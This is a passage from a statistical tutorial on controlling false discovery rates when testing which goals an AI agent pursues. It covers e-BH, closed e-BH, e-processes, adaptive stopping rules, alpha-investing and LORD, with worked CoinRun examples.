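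The choice between BH and e-BH also depends on whether the evidence was first computed as p-values or e-values. Wang and Ramdas say that e-BH will typically reject no more than BH if the only available e-values are converted from p-values. If the only available p-values are reciprocals of e-values, e-BH is the better choice because it needs no correction for dependence.

When tests share episodes, BH without a correction can exceed its nominal false discovery rate, but results for normal measurements suggest that the excess may often be small. For instance, Lyu and Wang prove that if all the hypotheses are true and no two one-sided measurements are positively correlated, BH at 5% makes a false rejection with probability at most 5.15%, however many hypotheses there are. But the excess is larger in Lei's worst cases, and counts of an AI system's choices are often far from normal. Uncorrected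 BH therefore seems acceptable for deciding which goals to test less in the next round. It is a poor basis for telling others that a system lacks a harmful goal, and e-BH is safer for that purpose if the e-values are valid.

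## Rejecting more goals at the same error level

The e-BH procedure usually makes fewer errors than its limit allows. An evaluator can therefore often reject more goals without raising α, either by using more information about the e-values or by using a better rule.

### Why e-BH errs less than it may

The proof of the e-BH guarantee replaces each true goal's contribution to the share of false rejections with a larger quantity, α/K times the goal's e-value. In the example with ten goals and α = 10%, e-BH rejects four goals, so each false rejection contributes 1/4. For the goal with an e-value of 400, the larger quantity is 4, which is 16 times that contribution. For the goal with an e-value of 19, which e-BH does not reject, it is 0.19, although the actual contribution is zero.

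According to *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration*, the two quantities are equal only if each true goal's e-value is always either zero or exactly at the rejection threshold. Likelihood ratios rarely meet this condition. In the paper's simulation of 100 correlated measurements with ten false hypotheses, e-BH had an FDR close to zero, although the limit was 5%.

The e-BH procedure is also stricter than the evaluator requires when only some of the candidate goals are true. It keeps the FDR at or below αK₀/K, where K is the number of candidate goals and K₀ is the number that are true. If the evaluator accepts an FDR of 10% and only three of ten goals are true, the FDR is at most 3%.

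### Boosting when the null distribution is known

With ten goals and α = 10%, e-BH compares e-values only with the thresholds 100, 50, 33.3 and so on down to 10. An e-value of 114 has the same effect as 100, and one of 5.4 has the same effect as zero. The guarantee therefore holds as long as each e-value, rounded down to one of these thresholds or to zero, has an expectation of at most one when its hypothesis is true. Wang and Ramdas use this to boost e-values, multiplying each by the largest factor that keeps the rounded result within that limit.

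This example uses four levels to test the hypothesis that a CoinRun agent pursues the coin and misses it 10% of the time against the rival hypothesis that it misses the coin 70% of the time. The table shows how much each result counts in e-BH before and after boosting by a factor of 2.6.

| Coins missed | Probability if the goal is true | E-value | Counts as | Counts as, after boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
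| 0 or 1 | 94.77% | 0.26 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.86% | 5.4 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 0.36% | 114 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2,401 | 100 | 100 |

The expectation of the rounded e-value rises from 0.37 to 0.98. A factor above about 2.62 would raise the e-value for two misses to the next threshold, 14.3, and the expectation to 1.06.

Boosting helps converted p-values even more. If a p-value is uniformly distributed under the hypothesis and the evaluator converts it with the formula 1/(2√p), the boosting factor can be √(2/α), or about 6.3 at α = 5%. A p-value of 0.01 then gives an e-value of 32 instead of 5.

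Boosting requires the full distribution of the e-value under the goal hypothesis, which in practice means a fixed number of episodes and an exact behaviour model. It also leaves less margin for mistakes in that model. If agents that want the coin actually miss it 15% of the time, the rounded e-value in the table has an expectation of about 1.2 without boosting and 2.4 with it.

### Conditional calibration

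Boosting adjusts each e-value separately, so it cannot account for how many other goals e-BH will reject. Conditional calibration accounts for this by simulation. For each goal, the evaluator finds a summary of the data such that, if that goal hypothesis is true, the joint distribution of all the e-values given the summary is known. The evaluator then simulates many sets of e-values from this distribution, runs e-BH on each, and calculates the goal's average contribution to the FDR. If this is less than the goal's e-value allows, the evaluator can lower the goal's threshold until the contribution reaches that limit.

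The result always includes every goal that e-BH rejects. Simulation error raises the FDR limit by a small amount that the evaluator chooses beforehand, which was 0.5 percentage points in the simulation with 100 measurements.

In that simulation, conditional calibration closed much of the gap between e-BH and the ordinary BH procedure. The gain was largest when the rival was wrong. With a rival that predicted a mean of 1, e-BH rejected very few hypotheses even when the true means were much higher, because a measurement had to be 5.8 standard deviations above zero to reach the threshold for ten rejections. Conditional calibration still rejected many of the false hypotheses. It also generally rejected more than boosting did.

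Sun, Cai and Zhong (2025) note in *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* that the required summaries and simulations may be hard to derive for widely used procedures. Goals pose a more basic difficulty, because an overlapping goal hypothesis does not determine the joint distribution of the e-values. An exclusive hypothesis can determine it, but exclusive goals need no correction.

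### Randomised thresholds

An evaluator can also reject more goals by randomly rounding an e-value that lies between two thresholds to one of them. In the example, the fifth-largest e-value is 19, between the thresholds 16.7 and 20. The evaluator rounds it up to 20 with probability 70% and down to 16.7 otherwise. The average is still 19, so the new number is a valid e-value. If it becomes 20, e-BH rejects at least five goals instead of four. If it becomes 16.7, e-BH rejects the same goals as it would with 19.

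Ziyu Xu and Aaditya Ramdas proposed this method in 2023. It needs no knowledge of the e-values' distributions or dependence, and Xu and colleagues show that it can extend any procedure that uses e-values to control the FDR. But two evaluators with the same data can reject different goals. An evaluator who dislikes the first draw may also be tempted to draw again, which would invalidate the guarantee. Publishing the random seed before the evaluation prevents this, but a developer would still struggle to defend a claim that a model lacks a harmful goal if the claim depended on a random number.

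### Weights chosen in advance

The last step of the e-BH proof only requires that the true goals' expected e-values sum to at most K. The evaluator can therefore multiply the e-values by fixed weights that average one. Goals the evaluator already thinks the system is unlikely to pursue get weights above one, which makes them easier to reject.

Suppose the evaluator gives five of the ten goals a weight of 1.5 and the other five a weight of 0.5. If the five favoured goals have the largest e-values, the fifth-largest rises from 19 to 28.5 and e-BH rejects five goals instead of four. If they have the smallest, the five largest e-values are halved and e-BH rejects only two. The FDR limit holds in both cases, as long as the evaluator chose the weights before seeing the data.

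Weights can also reflect how serious an error would be. Giving a harmful goal a weight of 0.5 doubles the e-value needed to reject it, and the evaluator can add the other 0.5 to the weights of goals where a mistake matters less.

### Closed e-BH

Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Bringing closure to FDR control*, improve on e-BH without any extra information or randomness. Their procedure, closed e-BH, applies the idea of closed testing to the FDR. A set R of goals may be rejected if, for every non-empty set S of hypotheses,

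mean e-value over S ≥ |R∩S| / (α|R|),

where |R| is the number of goals in R and |R∩S| is the number that are in both sets. If the true hypotheses were exactly those in S, |R∩S|/|R| would be the share of false rejections. The condition therefore says that this share must be at most α times the average evidence against the hypotheses in S.

The proof takes two lines. Let N be the set of true hypotheses. If N is empty there are no false rejections, and otherwise the condition holds for S = N:

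1. share of false rejections = |R∩N|/|R| ≤ α × (mean e-value over N).
2. Taking expectations, FDR ≤ α × 1 = α, because an average of valid e-values has an expectation of at most one however they are related.

Every set that e-BH rejects meets this condition, so closed e-BH never rejects fewer goals. It often rejects more, because the average over S also uses any amount by which e-values exceed the e-BH threshold, as well as the e-values of goals in S that are not in R.

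Consider again the e-values 400, 120, 60, 26, 19, 15, 8, 3, 0.9 and 0.2 with α = 10%. To test whether the eight largest can be rejected, the evaluator does not need to go through all 1,023 non-empty sets. For a given number of goals from inside R and a given number from outside, the hardest set to pass is the one with the smallest e-values, which leaves 24 comparisons. The closest are these:

| E-values in S | Mean | Required |
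|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 3, 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 3, 0.9, 0.2 | 1.37 | 1.25 |
| 8, 3, 0.9, 0.2 | 3.03 | 2.5 |
| 15, 8, 3, 0.9, 0.2 | 5.42 | 3.75 |

All the comparisons succeed, so closed e-BH rejects eight goals where e-BH rejects four. It cannot reject nine, because that would require each of the nine to have an e-value of at least 10/9, or about 1.11, and the ninth e-value is 0.9. The third row is the tightest comparison. If the two smallest e-values were zero, that row's mean would be 1, and closed e-BH would reject only seven goals. Whether the evaluator can reject a goal may therefore depend on evidence about goals it does not reject.

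A more cautious improvement, minimally adaptive e-BH, rejects six of these goals. It checks that the mean of all the e-values is at least 1/α and then runs e-BH with α multiplied by K/(K − 1). If all K hypotheses are true, the first check limits the error to α. If at least one is false, ordinary e-BH at level α keeps the error at or below α(K − 1)/K, so running it at the higher level still keeps the error at or below α.

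Xu and colleagues compared closed e-BH with e-BH on the cryptocurrency data that Wang and Ramdas had used to test e-BH. At α = 5%, closed e-BH increased the number of rejections from 42 to 62 with half the wealth kept in the currency, and from 3 to 9 with buy-and-hold. At α = 20%, it increased the buy-and-hold rejections from 18 to 68. Xu and colleagues also report a 2026 proof by Liulei Sun and Ruodu Wang that closed e-BH is admissible, which means that no other valid rule using only the e-values can do better in some cases without doing worse in others.

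### The danger to a single true goal

Every rejected goal needs an e-value of at least 1/(α|R|), as the case where S is a single goal shows. This minimum falls as more goals are rejected. At α = 10%, it is 1.25 for eight rejections and 1 for ten.

Suppose ten goals are mutually exclusive. Nine are false and have e-values of 1,000, and the evaluator has no evidence about the true one, so its e-value is always 1. Closed e-BH then rejects all ten goals every time, just as an evaluator who rejected the whole list without looking at it would. The true goal is always rejected, but the FDR is exactly 10%, which is within the limit.

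The problem also arises with ordinary evidence. Suppose an evaluator tests 40 exclusive goals at α = 5% and has very strong evidence against 39 of them. The remaining goal, getting the coin, is the true one, but the evaluator has watched only three CoinRun levels that bear on it. Closed e-BH rejects the coin goal if its e-value is at least 20/40 = 0.5. Missing one coin in three gives an e-value of 7 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.78, which slightly favours the goal but is enough to reject it. An agent that pursues the coin misses at least one of three coins 27% of the time. Under the plain threshold of 20, rejection would require three misses, which happen 0.1% of the time. The FDR of closed e-BH is still only 0.7%, because the false rejection is one of 40 rejections.

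Assuming that the goals are mutually exclusive does not help. It lets the evaluator ignore every set S with more than one goal, because those goals cannot all be true, and this makes the condition easier to meet. Controlling the family-wise error rate instead would help, and that leads back to the threshold of 1/α.

Overlapping lists have the same weakness when few of the goals are true. The evaluator can guard against it by rejecting only a set that meets the closed e-BH condition and whose e-values are all at least 1/α. By Markov's inequality, each true goal then has at most an α chance of being rejected, as with e-BH. In the example with ten goals, the goals with the six largest e-values meet both conditions, so the evaluator still rejects two more goals than with e-BH.

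### Choices after seeing the results

The closed e-BH condition usually allows many sets of goals to be rejected, and the evaluator may choose among them for any reason after looking at all the data. This is valid because the proof bounds the share of false rejections in every allowed set by the same quantity, so even the allowed set with the largest share has an expected share of at most α.

Unlike e-BH, closed e-BH allows a report on just the two harmful goals in the example, with e-values of 60 and 26. It would not allow a report on just the goals with e-values of 19 and 15, because the mean of 15, 3, 0.9 and 0.2 is 4.8 and the condition requires at least 5. The evaluator may therefore drop rejected goals only if the shorter list also passes the test.

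Xu and colleagues prove that this flexibility is general. According to their e-closure principle, a procedure controls the FDR if and only if it is a case of the condition above, with some suitable e-value for each set S in place of the mean. The same holds for the family-wise error rate and other expected losses. Three kinds of choice can then wait until after the data:

- Which allowed set to reject.
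- Which error rate to control. For example, the goals with e-values of 400, 120 and 60 each pass the condition alone, so rejecting those three also keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 10%.
- The level α, with a guarantee on the expected ratio of the share of false rejections to α, as for e-BH. The e-values must not depend on α, which excludes boosted ones.

The evaluator must still fix in advance the list of hypotheses, the bets behind the e-values and the method for averaging the e-values. The guarantee also holds only on average over all the choices the evaluator might have made, so the error rate can exceed α among the evaluations in which the evaluator ended up choosing, say, a short list.

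### Closed BH for p-values

*A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) applies the principle to p-values. The resulting closed BH procedure never rejects fewer hypotheses than BH and is valid under the same positive dependence condition, PRDS, or a somewhat weaker one. When some p-values are much smaller than BH needs, closed BH uses that extra evidence to make hypotheses with larger p-values easier to reject. Xu and colleagues improve the BY procedure in a similar way for p-values with unknown dependence.

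The table gives the number of rejections at α = 5% on four data sets that statisticians often use as illustrations.

| Hypotheses | BY | Closed BY | BH | Closed BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| 50 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| 4,919 | 614 | 677 | 1,340 | 1,412 |
| 7,128 | 617 | 648 | 1,249 | 1,275 |

Closed BH improves most on BH when many hypotheses are false and BH already rejects many of them. With 40 goals and only a handful of rejections, the two give almost the same result. Closed BH also leaves the evaluator hardly any choice afterwards, because all the non-empty sets it allows have the same size. The evaluator therefore usually cannot go back to the shorter BH list.

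### Which remedy to use

For exclusive goals, the plain threshold of 1/α makes all these remedies unnecessary, and closed e-BH is unsafe.

For overlapping goals tested on shared episodes, closed e-BH is a good default when the list of rejected goals is used only to choose which goals to test less in the next round. It needs no assumptions beyond those of e-BH, and free software in R and Python can do the comparisons. When the evaluator wants to tell others that a system lacks certain goals, every rejected goal should also have an e-value of at least 1/α. Giving harmful goals low weights in advance further protects against falsely rejecting them.

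Boosting suits short, fixed-length test batteries when the evaluator has checked the behaviour model against agents with known goals. Conditional calibration is worth the effort only if the evaluator can simulate the evidence about all the goals together, which is seldom possible when the goal hypotheses overlap. Randomised thresholds are best kept for automated screening, where nobody has to defend an individual rejection. An evaluator who has accurate p-values should use closed BH if they come from separate episodes for each goal, and closed BY if they come from shared episodes.

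## Gathering behaviour adaptively and deciding when to stop

Evaluators usually look at results as they arrive rather than waiting until all the behaviour is collected. They test the goals still in doubt and stop when the list of rejected goals is long enough or the budget runs out. E-values allow this as long as they remain valid whenever the evaluator stops.

### E-processes and Ville's inequality

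Checking an ordinary p-value repeatedly raises the error rate. Suppose an evaluator tests the hypothesis that a CoinRun agent pursues the coin and misses it 10% of the time. The evaluator recalculates the p-value after each of 20 levels and rejects the hypothesis as soon as the p-value is 5% or less. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of rejecting it is about 9% and approaches 100% as the number of levels grows.

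An e-process is a running e-value that remains an e-value whenever the evaluator stops. The stopping rule may depend on everything known so far, but not on future observations. The running product of likelihood ratios is an e-process because each new factor has an expected value of one, given the record so far. Choosing when to stop therefore cannot raise the product's expected value, just as a gambler in a fair game cannot raise her average wealth by choosing when to leave.

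Some e-values are not e-processes, such as the earlier one for paired choices whose rates only average 70%.

Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, extends Markov's inequality to the whole run of an e-process. If the hypothesis is true,

P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

If the evaluator stops the first time the e-process reaches 1/α, the stopped value has an expectation of at most one, so Markov's inequality limits the chance of a false rejection to at most α. An evaluator testing one goal at α = 5% can therefore check after every episode and reject the first time the e-value reaches 20. The rejection stands even if the e-value later falls. The evaluator can apply the threshold of 20 for exclusive goals and the Bonferroni threshold of 800 for 40 overlapping goals in the same way.

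### The testing loop

Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2021), in *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing*, combine e-processes with e-BH. A bandit problem is one in which a gambler repeatedly decides which of several slot machines to play next. Applied to goals, their method is a loop:

1. Choose the next task, using all the results so far.
2. Run the episode and multiply the e-value of each goal it bears on by that goal's likelihood ratio. Leave the other e-values unchanged.
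3. Apply e-BH to the current e-values of all the goals.
4. Stop and report the rejected goals, or return to step 1.

Suppose four overlapping goals have e-values of 24, 12, 3 and 0.4, and α is 10%. The e-BH thresholds are 40, 20, 13.3 and 10, so the evaluator cannot reject any goal yet. The next task offers a choice between an option that serves the second and third goals and one that serves neither. If the system chooses the latter, and this doubles both goals' e-values, they become 24 and 6. The first and second goals now have e-values of at least 20, so the evaluator rejects them.

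Xu and colleagues prove that e-BH keeps the false discovery rate (FDR) at or below α under any rule for choosing tasks and deciding when to stop. This holds because stopped e-processes are e-values, and e-BH controls the FDR for any e-values. With p-values, adaptive testing requires a correction even if the data for different goals are independent. For 40 goals and an FDR of 5%, the bounds Xu and colleagues derive require the full Benjamini–Yekutieli correction.

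Adaptive testing relies more on the accuracy of the behaviour model, because each goal hypothesis must give correct probabilities for every task the evaluator might choose. For example, the system described earlier always favours goal k on 70% of prompts and never on the rest. An evaluator who sees it fail to favour k once could keep offering similar prompts. Each such failure doubles the e-value, so ten would raise it to 1,024 even though the goal hypothesis is true.

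### What the stopping decision may depend on

The guarantee requires each goal's e-process to remain valid under stopping rules that use the evidence about every goal. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, explain this condition in terms of filtrations, which are records of what is known at each moment. A goal's local filtration contains only the evidence used to test that goal, while the global filtration contains the evidence for all of them. A rule such as "stop after ten rejections" uses the global filtration because it depends on the results for every goal.

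Their counterexample has two sequences of fair coin tosses, each with its own e-process. The e-value for the first sequence is multiplied by 1.5 after heads and by 0.5 after tails. It is valid if the evaluator sees only that sequence. But the second sequence runs one toss ahead, so its first toss reveals the second toss of the first sequence. The evaluator continues to a second toss only if it will be heads:

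| First toss | Second toss | Tosses before stopping | E-value when stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 2 | 2.25 |
| Heads | Tails | 1 | 1.5 |
| Tails | Heads | 2 | 0.75 |
| Tails | Tails | 1 | 0.5 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the expectation is 1.25 instead of 1. The same problem could arise if two teams scored one set of recorded episodes against different goals, one team was an episode ahead, and a manager used both teams' results to decide when to stop.

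An e-value calculated from only part of the data can also become invalid if the decision to stop uses the rest. In *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, Choe and Ramdas (2026) simulated random sequences of zeros and ones and tested whether they were random. One of their e-processes used only a score for how unusual each observation was, and was valid for stopping rules based on those scores. But when they stopped at the first run of five zeros, which requires the raw data, the stopped e-value averaged 1.39, above the limit of 1. An evaluator who calculates e-values from a grader's scores but decides when to stop by reading transcripts takes a similar risk, especially if the transcripts reveal what the agent plans to do next.

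Wang and colleagues give a condition that rules out such leaks. Given the task, the system's behaviour must not depend on anything in earlier episodes. The evaluator may still use all earlier results to choose tasks, and may look at the next task before deciding whether to stop. Within an episode, the evidence about different goals may be related in any way. A fixed model whose memory is cleared between episodes should meet this condition if the evaluator updates the evidence on all the goals together after each episode. If an agent keeps its memory, the likelihood ratios must use probabilities conditioned on the whole record, including the memory's contents.

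If the condition fails, Ville's inequality still applies to the highest value the e-process ever reaches, so fixed thresholds remain safe. But the FDR of e-BH then has only the looser limit that applies to BH under arbitrary dependence, which is 21% for 40 goals at α = 5%.

### Why a rejection can vanish

Even with valid e-processes, new data can undo a rejection. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, show the problem with two hypotheses. At α = 5%, e-BH rejects one hypothesis if its e-value is at least 40, or both if both e-values are at least 20. With invented numbers, their example might run as follows:

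| Stage | First e-value | Second e-value | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 10 | Neither |
| After more data on the second | 30 | 25 | Both |
| After more data on the first | 15 | 25 | Neither |

The last step removes both rejections, although the evaluator has learned nothing new about the second hypothesis. If the evaluator had collected both sets of data at once, the e-values would have gone straight from 30 and 10 to 15 and 25, and e-BH would never have rejected anything.

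The evaluator cannot validly go back and report the list from the second stage because it was the longest. A stopping rule can't depend on what comes later, and the evaluator can't tell when the list is at its longest without that knowledge.

Tavyrikov and colleagues call a procedure carefree if collecting more data never reverses a rejection. Applying e-BH to each e-process's running maximum, the highest value it has reached so far, would preserve every rejection because running maxima never fall, but a running maximum is not generally an e-process. For example, if an e-process starts at 1 and moves to 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, its running maximum after one step is 1.5 or 1, with an expectation of 1.25.

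Their counterexample shows that this can raise the FDR above α. Two hypotheses are both true. With probability 1 − 2α, both e-processes start at zero and stay there. Otherwise, both start at 1/(2α), which is 10 when α is 5%. At each later step, three outcomes are equally likely:

- Both e-values halve.
- The first doubles and the second halves.
- The first halves and the second doubles.

The e-processes are each valid but tend to peak at different times, and using their running maxima treats those peaks as if they had occurred together. In a million simulated runs, the FDR was about 1.08α, or 5.4% at α = 5%. Closed e-BH and the averaging methods for controlling the family-wise error rate, such as e-Holm, also fail in this example. If the e-processes are independent, e-BH with running maxima does control the FDR.

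### Adjusters and their price

An adjuster is an increasing function that turns a running maximum back into a valid e-process. A non-negative increasing function A is an adjuster if the area under A(x)/x², for x from 1 to infinity, is at most one. This works because, by Ville's inequality, the reciprocal of the running maximum is a valid p-value at any time, and applying an adjuster is the same as converting that p-value into an e-value with a calibrator.

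Tavyrikov and colleagues use two adjusters:

A(E) = √E − 1 and A(E) = (E − 1 − ln E)/(ln E)².

The first adjuster turns a maximum of 100 into 9, and the second turns it into about 4.5. The second gives a larger value for maxima above about 5,300, turning 10,000 into 118 where the first gives 99. To reach an adjusted value of 800, the maximum must be about 640,000 with the first adjuster and 107,000 with the second. In the earlier example of paired choices, the second adjuster would raise the typical number of choices needed from about 35 to about 60.

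The e-BH procedure controls the FDR when applied to adjusted maxima, and a rejected goal stays rejected as more behaviour is gathered. Choe and Ramdas prove that adjusted maxima also remain valid when information from outside the goal's own filtration leaks into the stopping decision.

To measure how much power the adjusters lose, Tavyrikov and colleagues simulated 200 hypotheses about correlated normal measurements, with a mean of 0 for true hypotheses and 0.1 for false ones. They generated 2,000 observations per hypothesis and averaged the results over 10,000 repetitions. Both adjusters kept the FDR below its limit but rejected appreciably fewer false hypotheses. Unadjusted running maxima also stayed below the limit in this simulation, because e-BH is conservative. The excess in the two-hypothesis example may therefore be rare in practice, but an evaluator who relies on that has no guarantee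 that the FDR is at most α.

A less demanding remedy is to freeze each goal's e-value when e-BH rejects the goal. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves that e-BH never withdraws a rejection if the evaluator collects evidence only about goals not yet rejected. The frozen e-values stay above the threshold they have already met, however the other e-values change. When goals share episodes, the evaluator can keep using the episodes for the remaining goals and stop updating the e-values of rejected ones. This is valid because each e-process may have its own stopping time.

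Freezing does not help in the first row of the table above, where the e-value of 30 can fall before e-BH has rejected anything. It also does not protect rejections by closed e-BH, which can depend on the e-values of goals that remain on the list. A frozen e-value also leaves out later behaviour that favours the rejected goal. If a harmful goal's frozen e-value is 60 but would have fallen to 2, the evaluator should publish both numbers.

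### Which goal to test next

The choice of tasks does not affect the error guarantee, but it affects how much behaviour the evaluator needs. Jamieson and Jain (2018), in *A Bandit Approach to Multiple Testing with False Discovery Control*, studied how to find treatments that are better than a baseline. Their rule calculates a plausible upper limit for each treatment's average effect, then samples the treatment with the highest limit among those not yet declared better than the baseline. A treatment can rank highly because it has done well or because it has had few trials. In simulations with an FDR limit of 5%, sampling all treatments equally took at least about three times as many samples as their rule to find 95% of the effective treatments. The rule helped even when all the effective treatments were equally good.

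Goals have no natural average effect to compare, so their e-values are compared instead. Xu and colleagues suggest testing the unrejected goal with the largest e-value as a greedy default. Lin and colleagues instead use each e-value's average growth rate, which is its logarithm divided by the number of samples taken for that hypothesis. For each unrejected hypothesis, their method, e-value-based posterior sampling (e-PS), draws a random number from a normal distribution centred on this rate, with a wider spread when there are fewer samples. It then tests the hypothesis with the highest draw.

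Suppose one goal has an e-value of 12 after 5 episodes and another has an e-value of 30 after 40 episodes. The greedy rule tests the second goal. The first goal's log e-value has grown by an average of 0.50 per episode and the second's by 0.085, so e-PS will usually test the first.

Lin and colleagues compared e-PS with the greedy rule and with random sampling of the unrejected hypotheses in three main designs, each run 500 times:

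| Design | FDR limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 simulated hypotheses, each with a 10% chance of being false | 5% | e-PS found far more false hypotheses than random sampling and generally more than the greedy rule |
| 140 jokes, testing which have a negative average rating | 10% | e-PS found more than both at the same budget |
| 500 texts read one token at a time, testing which carry a hidden watermark from a language model | 10% | The greedy rule led at first; e-PS overtook it as reading continued |

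The greedy rule finds the easy cases first, so it may be better when the budget is very small. With a larger budget, e-PS seems better.

None of these designs tested goals, and each query provided evidence about only one hypothesis. When an episode provides evidence about many goals, the evaluator chooses between tasks. A natural extension is to score each task by its expected log growth, summed over the goals not yet rejected. A task with expected log growth of 0.19 for each of six goals scores 1.14, slightly better than a task with 1.03 for one goal.

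Rules that aim for many rejections can also neglect the goals that matter most. A harmful goal that is hard to distinguish from its rivals may get few tests while the evaluator rejects harmless goals that are easier to rule out. Reserving some tests for harmful goals prevents this without affecting the guarantee on false rejections.

### A stopping protocol to fix in advance

No stopping rule can guarantee that the evaluator has found every false hypothesis. As Jamieson and Jain point out, a false hypothesis can be so close to the truth that no finite amount of data reveals the difference. The evaluator therefore needs a practical reason to stop. For data that arrive continuously, Xu and colleagues propose limiting the total time and the time since the last rejection.

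The FDR guarantee does not require the evaluator to choose the stopping rule in advance, but a written rule lets others check that the decision used only permitted information. A protocol for overlapping goals could be:

1. Fix the list of goals, their behaviour models, the method for choosing rivals, and α. Goals added during the study need separate rules, as does a list whose length depends on the data.
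2. Specify which tasks the evaluator may choose, and confirm that each goal hypothesis gives probabilities for all of them.
3. Clear the system's memory before each episode. Score the episode against every unrejected goal before anyone sees the next one.
4. Choose tasks by a stated rule, with a reserved share for harmful goals.
5. Run e-BH after each episode and freeze the e-values of rejected goals. If leaks between goals are possible, use adjusted maxima throughout.
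6. Stop when e-BH has rejected every goal, when the study reaches 2,000 episodes, or when 400 episodes have passed since the last rejection.
7. Report the final list, all the e-values, and the reason for stopping.

The numbers in step 6 are only examples. The permitted gap should depend on how quickly evidence accumulates. If ten goals remain and each needs about 35 choices of its own, a gap of 100 could end the study before most of them have been adequately tested.

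If more funding arrives later, the evaluator can resume from the final e-values, and the new list will have the same FDR limit.

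## Testing goals as they are proposed: alpha-investing and LORD

Evaluators often propose new candidate goals over several months, and a developer may need a decision on each one before anyone knows what the later goals will be or how many there will be. Statisticians call this online testing. They developed its methods for website experiments, clinical trials and shared databases, so the examples with goals in this section are invented. The methods are for overlapping goals, since mutually exclusive goals need no correction.

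### Why the simple approaches fail

Rerunning the BH procedure each time the list grows can revoke rejections that are already public. Suppose the first four goals have p-values of 0.4%, 1.2%, 3% and 20%. At α = 5%, BH rejects the first three. The evaluator then adds four goals with p-values above 20%, and BH on all eight rejects only the first two. After eight more such goals, BH rejects none, even though the evidence about the first three has not changed.

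Another approach is to divide α among the tests in advance, for example by testing the i-th goal at level α/2ⁱ. This keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α even if the p-values are dependent, and later tests never change earlier decisions. But the levels must add up to at most α, so on an endless list they shrink towards zero. With α = 5%, the tenth goal is tested at a level of about 0.005%. Making the levels proportional to 1/i² slows the decline, but the fortieth goal is still tested at only about 0.002%.

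### Alpha-investing

Foster and Stine (2008), in *Alpha-Investing*, proposed a method in which each rejection allows further testing. The evaluator starts with a small error budget, called wealth, and chooses a level αⱼ before each test using only earlier results. The wealth falls by αⱼ/(1 − αⱼ) if the test does not reject the goal and rises by a fixed amount if it does. The evaluator may not choose a level whose potential loss exceeds the current wealth.

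With a starting wealth of 0.0475, a level of 0.01 and a payout of 0.05, each failure to reject costs 0.01/0.99, or about 0.0101. Four failures leave about 0.0071, which is too little for a fifth test at the same level. If the third test rejects its goal instead, the account looks like this:

| Test | Result | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not rejected | 0.0374 |
| 2 | Not rejected | 0.0273 |
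| 3 | Rejected | 0.0773 |
| 4 | Not rejected | 0.0672 |

The evaluator can now afford six more failures.

The charge is just large enough to pay for the risk of a false rejection. Let R be the number of rejections so far, V the number of false ones and W the wealth, and consider the balance

α(R + η) − V − W,

where α is the payout and η is a constant, here 0.95. The balance starts at 0.05 × 0.95 − 0.0475 = 0. A correct rejection leaves it unchanged, because αR and W both rise by α. A failure to reject raises it by αⱼ/(1 − αⱼ), and a false rejection lowers it by 1. If the goal hypothesis is true and the test rejects it with probability at most αⱼ, the expected change is at least

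(1 − αⱼ) × αⱼ/(1 − αⱼ) − αⱼ = 0.

The expected balance is therefore never negative. The wealth cannot be negative either, so the expectation of V is at most α times the expectation of R + η.

### The modified false discovery rate

Alpha-investing therefore limits the modified false discovery rate (mFDR), which is the expected number of false rejections divided by the expected number of all rejections, usually with a constant η added to the denominator. If η = 0.95 and every goal hypothesis is true, the bound implies that the expected number of false rejections is at most 0.05.

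The FDR is the average of a ratio and the mFDR is a ratio of averages, so the two can differ widely. Suppose an evaluation rejects two goals, both correctly, 95% of the time, and rejects 38 goals, all wrongly, the other 5% of the time. The FDR is 5%. The expected number of false rejections is 0.05 × 38 = 1.9, and the expected number of correct ones is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so with η = 0 the mFDR is 50%.

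The mFDR can also be lower than the FDR. If an evaluation correctly rejects 20 goals 90% of the time and wrongly rejects a single goal the other 10%, the FDR is 10% but the mFDR is only about 0.6%. An evaluator who will publish one list should probably prefer the FDR, because the mFDR can be low even when short lists are usually wrong.

Dependence between tests makes large gaps between the FDR and the mFDR more likely. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2015) simulated correlated measurements and applied BH with the correction for arbitrary dependence. The FDR stayed below 5%, but the mFDR reached 45%.

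### From generalised alpha-investing to LORD

Aharoni and Rosset separated the charge from the test level in *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013). The evaluator pays a fee φⱼ for every test and receives a reward ψⱼ if the test rejects. The fee may not exceed the current wealth, and the reward must satisfy two limits:

ψⱼ ≤ φⱼ + b and ψⱼ ≤ φⱼ/αⱼ + b − 1,

where b is a constant. Alpha-investing is the case in which the fee is αⱼ/(1 − αⱼ), which makes the two limits equal. A simpler choice is a fee of αⱼ, for which the reward can be at most b. With a level of 0.01 and b = 0.05, a failure then costs 0.01 and a rejection brings in 0.04 after the fee.

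Aharoni and Rosset proved control of the mFDR. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) extended the result to the FDR for independent p-values, provided that the starting wealth and b add up to at most α and the rule is monotone, meaning that an extra rejection never lowers a later test level. The original alpha-investing rule sets each level from the current wealth and is not monotone, since an extra rejection can lead to a larger bet and leave less wealth for later tests.

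In their 2015 paper, Javanmard and Montanari had already introduced two rules that set the levels directly. Both use a sequence of numbers βᵢ that add up to α.

- LOND (levels based on number of discoveries) tests the i-th goal at βᵢ × (number of earlier rejections + 1).
- LORD (levels based on recent discovery) uses β₁, β₂, β₃ and so on, and starts again from β₁ after each rejection.

For a list of at most 40 goals, LOND could use βᵢ = 0.05/40 = 0.125% throughout. It would then test the first goal at the Bonferroni level, and after three rejections it would test the next goal at 0.5%.

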